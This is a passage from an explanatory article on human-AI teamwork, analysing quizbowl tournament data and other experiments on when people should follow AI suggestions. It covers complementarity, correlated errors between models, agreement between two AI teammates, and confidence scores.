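Team A follows the AI as often as it should but on the wrong questions, so it would gain from learning where the AI is strong. Team B already follows the AI most readily on science questions and only needs to follow it less often. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance do not distinguish these two problems. Team A scores below the ideal on both, which could look like both too little and too much trust in the AI.

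In this example, even the ideal decision-maker under-relies in 17% of the relevant cases and over-relies in 25%. Gor and colleagues treat 0% as the optimum for both errors, although they accept that flawed questions and outdated information make it unattainable. The questions in this example have no flaws, but the errors remain because nobody can tell beforehand which science question the AI will get wrong.

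Some of the 11 over-reliance errors in the tournaments may have been sensible decisions of this kind. When a team was unsure and neither AI agreed with it, its first answer was wrong or missing in 810 cases and right in 6. Teams gave up three of those six right answers, but unless nearly all of the 810 were blanks, switching was still a good policy for an unsure team in that position.

Confident teams had a harder choice. When neither AI agreed with them, they were right in 56 of 213 cases (26%), so confidence alone was a poor reason to keep an answer. Yet they kept 51 of the 56 right answers, and they kept a wrong answer only 13 times when the AI output contained the right one. They must have had some other way to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, such as knowing enough about the subject to see that a suggestion didn't fit the clues.

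## When the team beats both its people and its AI

A team can do better with AI than without it and still do worse than the AI would have done alone. If people answer 40% of questions correctly, their AI system answers 80%, and the two together manage 70%, the people gained from the AI, but they would have scored more by copying it every time. Complementarity is the stricter result, in which the team outscores both:

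team accuracy > the larger of human accuracy and AI accuracy.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use "human-AI synergy" for a team that outperforms both its people and its AI working alone. They use "human augmentation" for the weaker result, in which the team only has to beat the humans. Augmentation is a sensible goal where law or safety requires a person to make the decision. Anyone who is free to let the AI answer alone needs to know whether the team also beats the AI.

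### What the quizbowl teams had to beat

Gor and colleagues compare the final answers from the 2025 tournaments with several benchmarks.

| Who answers each bonus part | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The players, before seeing suggestions | 42.8% |
| One of the team's two AI systems, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Whichever of the two AI systems is right, if either is | 77.6% |
| Whoever is right among the players and both AI systems | 81.2% |
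| The team, after seeing suggestions | 81.7% |

The 77.6% is a demanding benchmark because nobody could reach it without knowing the answers in advance. It also counts lucky guesses. If two AI systems guessed at random on yes-or-no questions, each would be right half the time, but at least one would be right on 75% of the questions. A team could therefore choose sensibly and still fall well short of it.

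The random pick, though, is too easy to beat, since a team may notice which of its AI systems is better and stick with it. A fair benchmark would be the accuracy of each team's better AI over a whole game. Gor and colleagues don't report this figure, but it must be between 59.4% and 77.6%, so the teams beat it too.

The teams may not have beaten the best AI system in the competition. If the top agent's 80% accuracy applies to bonus questions, that agent alone would have scored within two percentage points of the average team's 81.7%. With 1,440 decisions, the standard error of the teams' accuracy is at least one point, so a gap that small could be due to chance. But most teams had to play with weaker agents, and a team that always had the best one might have scored well above 81.7%. The tournaments therefore show complementarity between players and the AI teammates they had, but not that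 players were needed to get the most right answers.

The benchmarks also indicate that most of what the players added to a randomly chosen AI came from judging its answers against the other AI's, which software might also learn to do. Both AI systems were right on 41.2% of the parts, and exactly one was right on 36.4%. Picking the right answer whenever only one AI had it would add up to 18.2 points compared with picking at random. The players' own knowledge could add much less, because they had a right first answer that neither AI had on only 3.6% of the parts.

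### What other experiments found

The quizbowl result is unusual. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The review compares experiments with different scoring systems using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. On average, the combinations scored higher than people alone (*g* = 0.64, a medium to large effect) but lower than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

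Some conditions changed the result a great deal.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People more accurate than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI more accurate than the people | −0.54 |
| Choosing among a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, as in quizbowl. The AI systems in the tournaments were on average more accurate than the players, so based on the review, one would have expected the teams to do worse than their AI.

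Most of these experiments predate the wide use of language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI systems, points out that the review found no overall effect among its studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer evidence suggests that this was not the start of an improvement. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) restricted a second meta-analysis to generative AI and had AI agents find the papers and extract the results. By October 2026 it included 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Removing outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

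The second estimate rests on less data than the size of the project suggests. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came with a measurement of the AI alone. Humans checked the agents' work on 30 papers at each stage. The meta-analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to lag behind the newest models. Still, in two largely separate bodies of research, AI usually helps people, but people working with AI usually fail to outperform whichever is better alone, the person or the AI.

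In the newer data, teams came closer to outperforming both their people and their AI when the people and the AI handled different parts of the task. In the quizbowl bonus, however, the players and both AI systems all attempt the whole question.

### Two conditions for complementarity

The arithmetic for a single AI system shows why complementarity is hard to achieve. The team's gain over people alone is again *b* × *s* − *c* × *m*, where *b* is the share of questions that only the AI gets right, *c* the share that only the people get right, and *s* and *m* the rates at which people switch in each case. Leaving aside new answers, the team's gain over the AI is

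team accuracy − AI accuracy = *c* × (1 − *m*) − *b* × (1 − *s*).

Both gains have to be positive. If the people know nothing that the AI doesn't, *c* is zero and the second gain can't be positive, however good their judgment. So the people and the AI must make their errors on different questions.

The people must also be able to tell which answer is right. Suppose they can't, and switch equally often whether the suggestion is right or wrong, so that *s* = *m*. Since *b* − *c* is the gap between the AI's accuracy and theirs, the first formula becomes

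team accuracy = human accuracy + *s* × (AI accuracy − human accuracy).

This always lies between the two accuracies, so the team can never beat both.

In one experiment in the 2024 review, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with AI scored 69%. They could have reached 69% by following the AI on a random 78% of disagreements, without judging individual suggestions. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and people with AI scored 90%. Random switching cannot produce that score, so the participants must have recognised some of the AI's errors.

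Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. People's reluctance to give up their own answers may also contribute. Someone more accurate than the AI loses little by keeping their own answers, and needs only a few good switches for the team to be more accurate than either alone. But a person who is less accurate than the AI has to give up most of their answers just to match its accuracy.

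### Which questions each side gets right

The tournament questions only partly met the first condition. 45% of them favoured the AI systems, and only 11% favoured the players. If the players' knowledge had been unrelated to the AI systems', the players would have been right on 42.8% of the parts that both systems missed, or 9.6% of all parts, but the actual figure was 3.6%. The players missed most of the questions that the AI systems missed, although the question writers had tried to avoid this.

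Earlier quizbowl data give some idea of where each side's strengths lay. In *Do great minds think alike?*, Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024) analysed over 300,000 responses from 155 players and about 70 AI systems. Their statistical model, CAIMIRA, estimates several skills for each answerer instead of one overall ability. For each question, it estimates the difficulty on each skill and how relevant that skill is. The predicted chance of a right answer rises the more the answerer's skills exceed the question's difficulty, with each skill weighted by its relevance.

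The model produced five groups of skills. People did best on abductive recall, the paper's term for questions whose clues describe something indirectly and avoid names. A question might recount a character's actions in a novel without naming the character or author or quoting any well-known phrase. Large language models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B did better on history questions with specific people, places and events, such as one asking who died from a crossbow bolt while besieging a particular castle. People and language models both did well on science questions.

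These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and even then GPT-4 Turbo matched individual players on some of the complex indirect questions. The questions had been public since 2011, so the models may have seen them in training. Many of the "human" answerers were also groups, which can know more than any of their members. The researchers assembled these groups from players of similar skill and used a majority vote when several members had answered the same question.

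### Recognising the right answer

Quizbowl meets the second condition better than most tasks that researchers have studied. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation produces complementarity only if people can use it to check the answer. It gives the example of a maze, where finding a route takes time but anyone can quickly check one that the AI has drawn. Similarly, a quizbowl player who couldn't think of nitrogen can confirm that its atomic number is halfway between boron's and fluorine's.

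Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. On 21 of them, including predicting reoffending and spotting fake reviews, the explanation offered no way to check the answer, and the team did not beat both the person and the AI working alone. On five, including an earlier quizbowl experiment, the explanation let people check the answer, and the team did beat both. On the other three, teams beat both without a checkable explanation, but they did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, and they already knew the results.

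A more recent trial fits the argument, though not conclusively. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked debt cases against seven legal requirements, with ten minutes per case. Half of them had an assistant built on GPT-4.1 that quoted relevant passages from the case files. The unaided students were less accurate than the assistant on all seven requirements. The aided students were more accurate than the assistant on six, by one to three percentage points, but none of these leads was statistically significant. On the seventh, they were two points less accurate. The comparison with people alone is cleaner than in the tournaments, because the unaided students' answers counted and they did not expect any help.

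People find it harder to improve on an AI when answers vary in quality rather than being right or wrong. Song, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Configurations and Prompt Guidance in Conversational AI for Question Answering*, had 31 people write replies to questions about iPhones, most of them with help from GPT-4. Raters placed GPT-4's replies above those from people alone and from people with GPT-4, although the overall differences were not significant. When Song and colleagues compared only the best seven replies from each condition, two of the human-AI conditions beat GPT-4 alone. That comparison favours conditions with more varied replies, and people can't count on their reply being among the best seven.

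### What human judgment adds as AI improves

Suppose players know 40% of the answers and their knowledge is unrelated to the AI's, so they are also right on 40% of the questions the AI gets wrong. Suppose also that they adopt the AI's answer 95% of the time when only the AI is right, and keep their own answer 90% of the time when only they are right. Both rates are close to those of the 2025 teams. The expected results per 1,000 questions are as follows.

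| AI accuracy | AI errors the players avoid | Right suggestions they reject | Net gain over the AI alone | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 144 | 18 | +126 | 72.6% |
| 70% | 108 | 21 | +87 | 78.7% |
| 80% | 72 | 24 | +48 | 84.8% |
| 90% | 36 | 27 | +9 | 90.9% |
| 95% | 18 | 28.5 | −10.5 | 94.0% |

The players' judgment is equally good in every row. As the AI improves, they have fewer errors to catch and more correct suggestions to reject by mistake. Overruling the AI helps the team a lot when the AI is right 60% of the time. The gain disappears at about 92%, and above that the team would do better to copy the AI. Even perfect judgment would add only 2 percentage points in the last row, compared with 16 in the first.

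The example favors the players because it assumes that they know as much about the questions the AI misses as about any others. In the tournaments, they were right on only 16% of the parts that both AI systems missed. Using 16% instead of 40% lowers the break-even point from 92% to about 84%. But a team that sees its AI make very few errors may overrule it less often. If the AI were 95% accurate, the team would need to adopt about 97% of its right suggestions to break even.

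The example also leaves out answers that neither side had at first, which can matter when people are able to question the AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed how 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B 39%. People working with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone, and people working with Llama beat both Llama and people alone. Participants also improved on questions that the model couldn't answer by itself. Part of this gain may have come from people's follow-up questions, which gave the model more than the one attempt it had when tested alone.

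Riedl and Weidmann got a much less favourable result when they applied the same analysis to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people received AI advice and explanations but could not reply. They found gains only on questions the AI got right. On every question it got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. The participants achieved between 21% and 38% of the improvement that a perfect choice between their own answer and the AI's would have brought. By a similar calculation, the quizbowl teams achieved all of it, since their final accuracy slightly exceeded the 81.2% in the table of benchmarks, even though they couldn't question their AI systems either. Their expertise, a second AI system, answers they could check and the low stakes of the first answer may all have helped.

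At an accuracy like GPT-4o's 71%, the worked example predicts a large gain from human judgment. The leading models of late 2026 often score well above that. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy and that at least one recent model had answered wrongly. The five best models still answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. Individual people scored 90.8% on the 136 original questions from which the researchers derived the rest. This overstates human accuracy, because the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three out of four people could answer.

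The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time. Someone who corrected all its errors would still lower its score if they also rejected more than one in 44 of its right answers. When Kelly and colleagues counted a question as correct only if a model answered each of four versions correctly on all four tries, the top five models averaged only 85.8%. A person could catch some of these errors, but asking the model again and checking whether its answer changes may be enough to catch the inconsistent ones.

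People can contribute more where a model consistently makes a mistake that they can spot at a glance. Across 19 question types, models tended to do better on those that people found harder (rank correlation −0.64). People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models had much more trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, and visual perception errors made up 73% of their wrong answers. The 2025 bonus questions were all text, but the images planned for 2026 may have given players more AI errors that they could recognise.

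## When two AI suggestions agree or disagree

Players in the 2025 tournaments had two AI teammates, so they could compare the two suggestions and treat a match or mismatch as a clue.

### Why agreement is evidence

A quiz question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two AI systems that are both wrong will often give different answers. An answer that both systems give is therefore more likely to be right than an answer that only one gives.

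How much more likely depends on how often their wrong answers coincide. Suppose each system is right on 60% of questions, and that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. Both are then right on 36% of questions and both wrong on 16%. If their answers match in a share *w* of the cases where both are wrong,

chance that an agreed answer is right = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16 × *w*).

| How often wrong answers match (*w*) | Systems agree | Agreed answer is right | Each system is right when they disagree |
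|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% of questions | 96% | 38% |
| 60% | 46% | 79% | 44% |
| 100% | 52% | 69% | 50% |

The last row describes a yes-no question, which has only one wrong answer, so agreement is much weaker evidence there than on an open-ended question such as the one about nitrogen.

A similar pattern appears when one model answers the same question many times. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed questions that 53 people had put to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times each. The more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. The correlation was between 0.31 and 0.59 on competition mathematics, where the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999, and between 0.20 and 0.38 on science questions with four options. The two sets also differ in subject and difficulty, so the number of possible answers may not fully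 explain the difference in correlation.

### Why AI systems make the same mistakes

Two systems built on the same model have learned the same errors from the same data. A different prompt may change how they present an answer but not what they have learned. In Ding's data, the full-size GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the science entries, and that answer was wrong on 48% of those entries. Asking the model again would usually not have exposed these errors.

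Some tournament teams may have been doing something close to that. According to Gor and colleagues' specifications, two of the eight bonus agents used only GPT-4o-mini, and another two used only GPT-4o. Two of the more elaborate agents used the same four models in different roles. Players knew the agents only by nicknames such as Magicarp, so they couldn't tell whether two matching suggestions came from different models or from one model with two prompts.

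Models from different companies share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third for random choice. For 349 models on a second set of questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Shared wrong answers were more common between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

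The table above assumes that the systems miss questions independently, which is also unrealistic. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that both of two models are wrong. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their error rates and *r* is the correlation between their errors,

chance that both are wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

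Both AI systems were wrong on 22.4% of the tournament parts. If they had been equally accurate and had erred independently, the figure would have been about 16.5%, so the correlation between their errors was roughly 0.25. Some of that correlation must come from questions that were hard for every system.

A correlation of that size, by itself, makes an agreed answer only slightly less reliable. In the example, it lowers the reliability from 96% to 95% if wrong answers match 10% of the time, and from 79% to 76% if they match 60% of the time. Agreement between two systems that miss the same hard questions can still be good evidence that an answer is right, provided their wrong answers differ.

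When two models are both wrong about a true-or-false claim, they have given the same answer. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on such claims and found that, in the worst cases, 37% of the claims two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 by one method of reading the models' judgments. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and by another method it rose slightly. The models' individual error rates accounted for about half of their joint errors, and mixing families doesn't lower those rates. A team choosing a second AI system would therefore do better to look for accuracy first.

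Differences in how two models write may indicate whether their suggestions are independent better than which companies made them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much space was saved by compressing two models' responses together, since larger savings mean the responses are more similar in structure. Pairs with less similar responses shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions, though the relationship was modest (average correlation −0.22). Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups.

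### What the quizbowl teams did with agreement

Gor and colleagues report that teams switched answers 82% of the time when both AI systems gave the same correct answer, compared with 68% on average. When the systems disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one system was right.

It is unclear which parts these percentages cover. They can't include every part on which both systems were right, because the players already had the answer on about half of those and had no reason to switch. They also can't be limited to parts where the players were wrong, because teams in that situation almost never rejected a correct answer that both systems gave. A team that agrees with one of two conflicting suggestions has less reason to switch than a team that both systems contradict, so part of the gap between 82% and 45% may come from how often teams needed a new answer.

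Among wrong first answers, under-reliance was 0.7% when the AI systems agreed (3 of 417 cases) and 6.2% when they disagreed (36 of 581). When the systems disagreed and players who lacked the right answer had to choose which one to believe, they still picked the right one 83.3% of the time.

Agreement between AI suggestions was also the most common basis for revising an answer. Gor and colleagues classified 682 revisions and attributed 55.0% to AI agreement and 33.9% to the players' own knowledge. But they counted every revision in which a team adopted a shared suggestion as following agreement. A player who saw "nitrogen" twice and immediately recognised it as correct would be counted this way, even though one suggestion might have been enough.

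The revisions based on agreement were right 100% of the time, partly because Gor and colleagues counted a revision only if the team's first answer or at least one suggestion was right. Suppose the right answer was nitrogen, the players said carbon, and both AI systems said oxygen. If the team switched to oxygen, the table would leave the case out because nobody had said nitrogen. Among the cases counted, a revision based on agreement could be wrong only if a team gave up a right answer for a wrong one that both systems shared, and no team did.

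The published counts allow a rough correction. The AI systems agreed on 417 questions that teams had first answered wrong. Teams switched to a correct shared answer in about 375 of these cases, and in three they kept their own answer although the shared one was correct. If they switched to a wrong shared answer in the remaining 39, the shared answer was right about 91% of the time. The general accuracy figures suggest a lower rate. The two systems agreed on 838 of 1,664 decisions, and if both were right on 41.2% of the total, or about 686, the shared answer was right about 82% of the time. At either rate, agreement would be a very useful but fallible clue on these questions.

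Gor and colleagues also write that over-reliance rose above 10% when both AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, but their table contradicts this. In the 421 cases it lists where the players were right and the systems agreed with each other, the team never gave up its answer. All 11 over-reliance errors happened when the systems disagreed. The figure in the text may come from a neighbouring column, which gives a rate of 12.9% (8 of 62) for cases where neither system supported the players' right answer. In those eight errors, the systems had made two different wrong suggestions. The tournaments therefore provide no evidence that agreement between two AI systems led experts to abandon a right answer. However, the systems may rarely have agreed on a wrong answer when the players were right, since this could have happened in at most 54 cases.

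### When one AI repeats the team's mistake

Teams did worst when one AI system repeated their wrong first answer and the other gave the right one. This happened 31 times, and teams kept the wrong answer 20 times (64.5%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 47% to 79%. Confident teams kept the wrong answer 17 times out of 21, and unsure teams 3 times out of 10.

Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. But showing this bias requires evidence that the teams gave the supporting AI more weight than it deserved. The weight it deserved depends on how often a first answer was right when exactly one AI system backed it.

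In the same table, the players' first answer was right and the two AI systems disagreed with each other in 245 cases. In at most 62 of these, neither system backed the players, so exactly one system backed a right first answer in 183 to 245 cases. In another 31 cases, exactly one system backed a wrong first answer and the other system was right. So when one system backed the players and either their side or the other system was right, the players' side was right 86% to 89% of the time.

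A simple calculation gives much the same result. Suppose the players are right 40% of the time and each AI system is right 60% of the time, independently of one another, and that when the players and an AI are both wrong, they give the same answer 10% of the time. The players and one AI are right while the other AI is wrong on 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 9.6% of questions. The players and one AI share a wrong answer while the other AI is right on 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 1.4%. The shared answer is therefore right in 87% of these conflicts. If wrong answers matched 60% of the time, that figure would fall to 53%, and the support of one AI would be nearly useless.

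In the tournaments, keeping an answer that one AI supported was a sensible rule. Gor and colleagues singled out 31 cases in which the supported answer was wrong, so the rule fails in all of them. The teams did better than the rule, avoiding the error in 11 of those 31 cases and giving up a right answer in only 3 of the 604 cases where it had AI support. In one online game, Magicarp repeated the players' answer with 95% confidence, and another system gave a different answer with 80% confidence. A player trusted the second system's explanation more because it cited the question itself, and the team switched to the right answer.

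None of this rules out confirmation bias. The teams may have had enough information to reject the wrong majority answer more often than they did. A researcher could test this by showing the three answers to equally skilled players who had not already chosen one. If those players chose the wrong majority answer less than 64.5% of the time, commitment to a first answer would be a likely cause of the difference.

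### Panels of three and five

When two AI systems disagree, there is no majority, and the team's own answer can break the tie. In a larger panel, most systems can agree while one differs. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AI systems. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. Each participant worked through 50 cases of one kind, answering before and after the advice. Each AI system was right on 35 of the 50.

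Three systems helped more than one system did on two of the tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. The difference on the reoffending task was not significant, and five systems were not significantly better than one on any task.

If the systems' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But all the systems were decision trees (simple chains of yes-no rules) that Tsuchiya and Baba had drawn from one model trained on 500 cases. The fourth and fifth suggestions therefore probably added less new information than their number implies.

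How the panel divided mattered more. The following table shows how often people in the five-AI condition who initially disagreed with the majority switched to its answer.

| Task | All five agree | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

When a single AI system disagreed with the rest of the panel, people switched their answers significantly less often on the reoffending and dating tasks, but not on the income task. A three-to-two split reduced switching further on all three tasks. People became more confident when the panel was unanimous. Their confidence did not change significantly when one of five systems disagreed, but it fell on all three tasks when one of three did.

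Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views because they weaken the pressure to conform, but the results for a single dissenter are less encouraging. In the reoffending task, people who had first disagreed with the majority ended up right 67% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 37% when one system dissented. With a dissenter, they adopted the majority's correct answers about half as often and were no better at resisting its wrong ones. In the income task, people who were right when the majority was wrong kept their answer 51% of the time when one system dissented and 20% when the panel was unanimous, but the difference was not significant.

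Dissent arose wherever the decision trees happened to disagree, which was probably on harder cases. The researchers did not assign it at random, so following a divided panel less often may simply have been good judgment.

### Agreement without information

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with a recommendation from an AI system that used both photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only this recommendation, while others also saw what the system concluded from the photographs and from the specifications separately. To separate the effect of seeing agreement from the information it carries about accuracy, the researchers chose cars for which the recommendation was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

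Participants who saw the two assessments agree followed the recommendation more often, whether or not it was right. Seeing them conflict did not change how often participants followed it. Agreement is usually informative, so following it is a reasonable habit, but it could not help participants here. A quizbowl team is in a similar position if it treats two AI teammates that run on the same model as independent.

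### Second opinions

A second opinion can also make people trust good advice less. In three experiments reported in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw recommendations from an AI system that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. Participants did not record a first answer, so over-reliance here means any agreement with a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means any disagreement with a right one.

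In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another person's judgment of each review. When that person usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the smaller change affected more reviews:

0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 6 = −1.5 percentage points.

Lu and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy. By the same arithmetic, this kind of second opinion would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about two thirds of the time.

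The participants made little distinction between helpful and harmful disagreement. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant without a second opinion followed the AI 87% of the time when it was right and 79% when it was wrong. When the second opinion came from a person who usually agreed with the AI but disagreed on that review, those figures fell to 67% and 55%. A second opinion that supported the AI did not make people follow it more. Mishra and colleagues found the reverse, perhaps because their conflicting assessments came from inside a single system that still gave one recommendation.

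The second experiment, with 516 people, tested whether the stated source of the second opinions mattered. Lu and colleagues told some participants that the opinions came from another person and others that they came from another AI system, although all were human judgments. The label made no significant difference. In two of the four groups with second opinions, accuracy was significantly lower than without them.

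The third experiment had 336 participants, and those offered a second opinion saw it only if they asked. Only about a third of them ever did. Lu and colleagues compared the 31 who asked for opinions that usually matched the AI's with similar people who had no such option. Those who asked agreed with wrong recommendations 47% of the time, compared with 61% for the other group, and their under-reliance was not significantly higher. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. They asked for an opinion only slightly more often on reviews the AI got wrong (51%) than on those it got right (47%).

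## Confidence scores and explanations as reasons to trust

In the 2025 tournaments, a team with no answer of its own could use the AI systems' confidence scores and explanations to decide which suggestion to believe.

### What a confidence score means

An AI system's confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often its answers are right. Of 100 answers that it gives with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. Even when the scores are not calibrated, answers with higher scores can be right more often.

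Confidence scores that rank answers well within each system may not be comparable between systems. Suppose System A is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 90%, and 40% of the time when its confidence is 80%. System B is right 85% of the time at 75% confidence and 65% of the time at 60%. Within each system, answers with higher confidence are right more often. But a team that chooses an answer from A at 80% confidence over one from B at 75% is choosing a 40% chance of being right over an 85% chance.

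Even calibrated scores can mislead, because calibration is an average over many questions. In the next example, half the questions are about science and half are about music.

| | Confidence on every question | Right on science | Right on music | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| System B | 70% | 50% | 90% | 70% |

Both systems are perfectly calibrated overall. If their errors are independent within each subject, then on questions that only one system gets right, choosing the answer with the higher score is right 95% of the time on science and 17% of the time on music. Each tournament game used questions on a theme, so a team could have had this problem for a whole game.

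Difficulty also changes what a confidence score means. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. The tournament questions were hard, and the different AI systems' scores were not put on a common scale.

### When teams went by the score

Of the 682 revisions that Gor and colleagues classified, 307 did not follow a suggestion that both AI systems shared. One author noted the teams' reasons from recordings of the games. The case counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

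| Basis for the new answer | Cases | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Players' own knowledge | 231 | 90.9% |
| An AI system's explanation | 30 | 83.3% |
| Apparently random | 22 | 50.0% |
| An AI system's reputation | 13 | 69.2% |
| Confidence score | 11 | 54.5% |

The paper's main text gives 52.3% for confidence scores instead of 54.5%, and describes this as barely better than chance. But 54.5% is six right answers out of 11, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 79%, so the scores may have been useless or fairly useful. Teams may also have used them mainly on questions where they had no other information to help them decide.

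A stronger test would take the more than 500 parts on which exactly one of the two AI systems was right and count how often that system had the higher confidence score. This would measure how informative the scores were, whether or not the players paid attention to them.

Gor and colleagues recommend putting the confidence scores of different systems on a common scale. The organisers could give all the systems the same practice questions, then replace each confidence score with the share of the system's answers at that score that were correct. The 80 practice questions the organisers used to select bonus agents would be too few for this. Five equal confidence bands would have only 16 questions each, so the standard error of each estimate would be about 12 percentage points. Correcting for subject as well would require many more questions.

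### What people make of stated confidence

Most chatbots do not show a confidence score, so people have to guess from the wording how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people do this. In a set of experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model internally assigned to its answer, which participants could not see.

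The main measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, which means the explanations left out information about reliability that the probabilities contained.

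Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers that came only with a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", a difference that could be due to chance.

People did respond to such phrases. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates came closer to the truth. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A quizbowl team with two AI systems has an advantage here, because doubting one suggestion gives the team a reason to take the other.

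More detailed displays of uncertainty have not helped much either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either a single score for the whole response, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

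Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scores for each reasoning step left agreement unchanged but made people less likely to check. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web less.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores may have been too overconfident to help. Another reason may be that the researchers chose questions to balance right and wrong answers, and also high and low uncertainty. If they balanced the two independently, the scores were unrelated to whether the answers were right, and no way of displaying them could have improved accuracy.

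Showing confidence can also lower people's trust in good information. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI search results to a representative sample of 4,927 Americans. People trusted the results less when coloured highlighting marked how certain the AI was, whether the certainty was high or low. The experiment measured trust and willingness to share, so it cannot show whether the extra caution led to better decisions.

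### What made an explanation convincing

Explanations give a team more information than a confidence score does. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation from the tournaments. Software calculated 49, including length, the presence of quotation marks and similarity to the question. GPT-4o rated the other eight, such as how coherent the reasoning was, from 1 to 5. The researchers tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI was right and which of two explanations a team chose.

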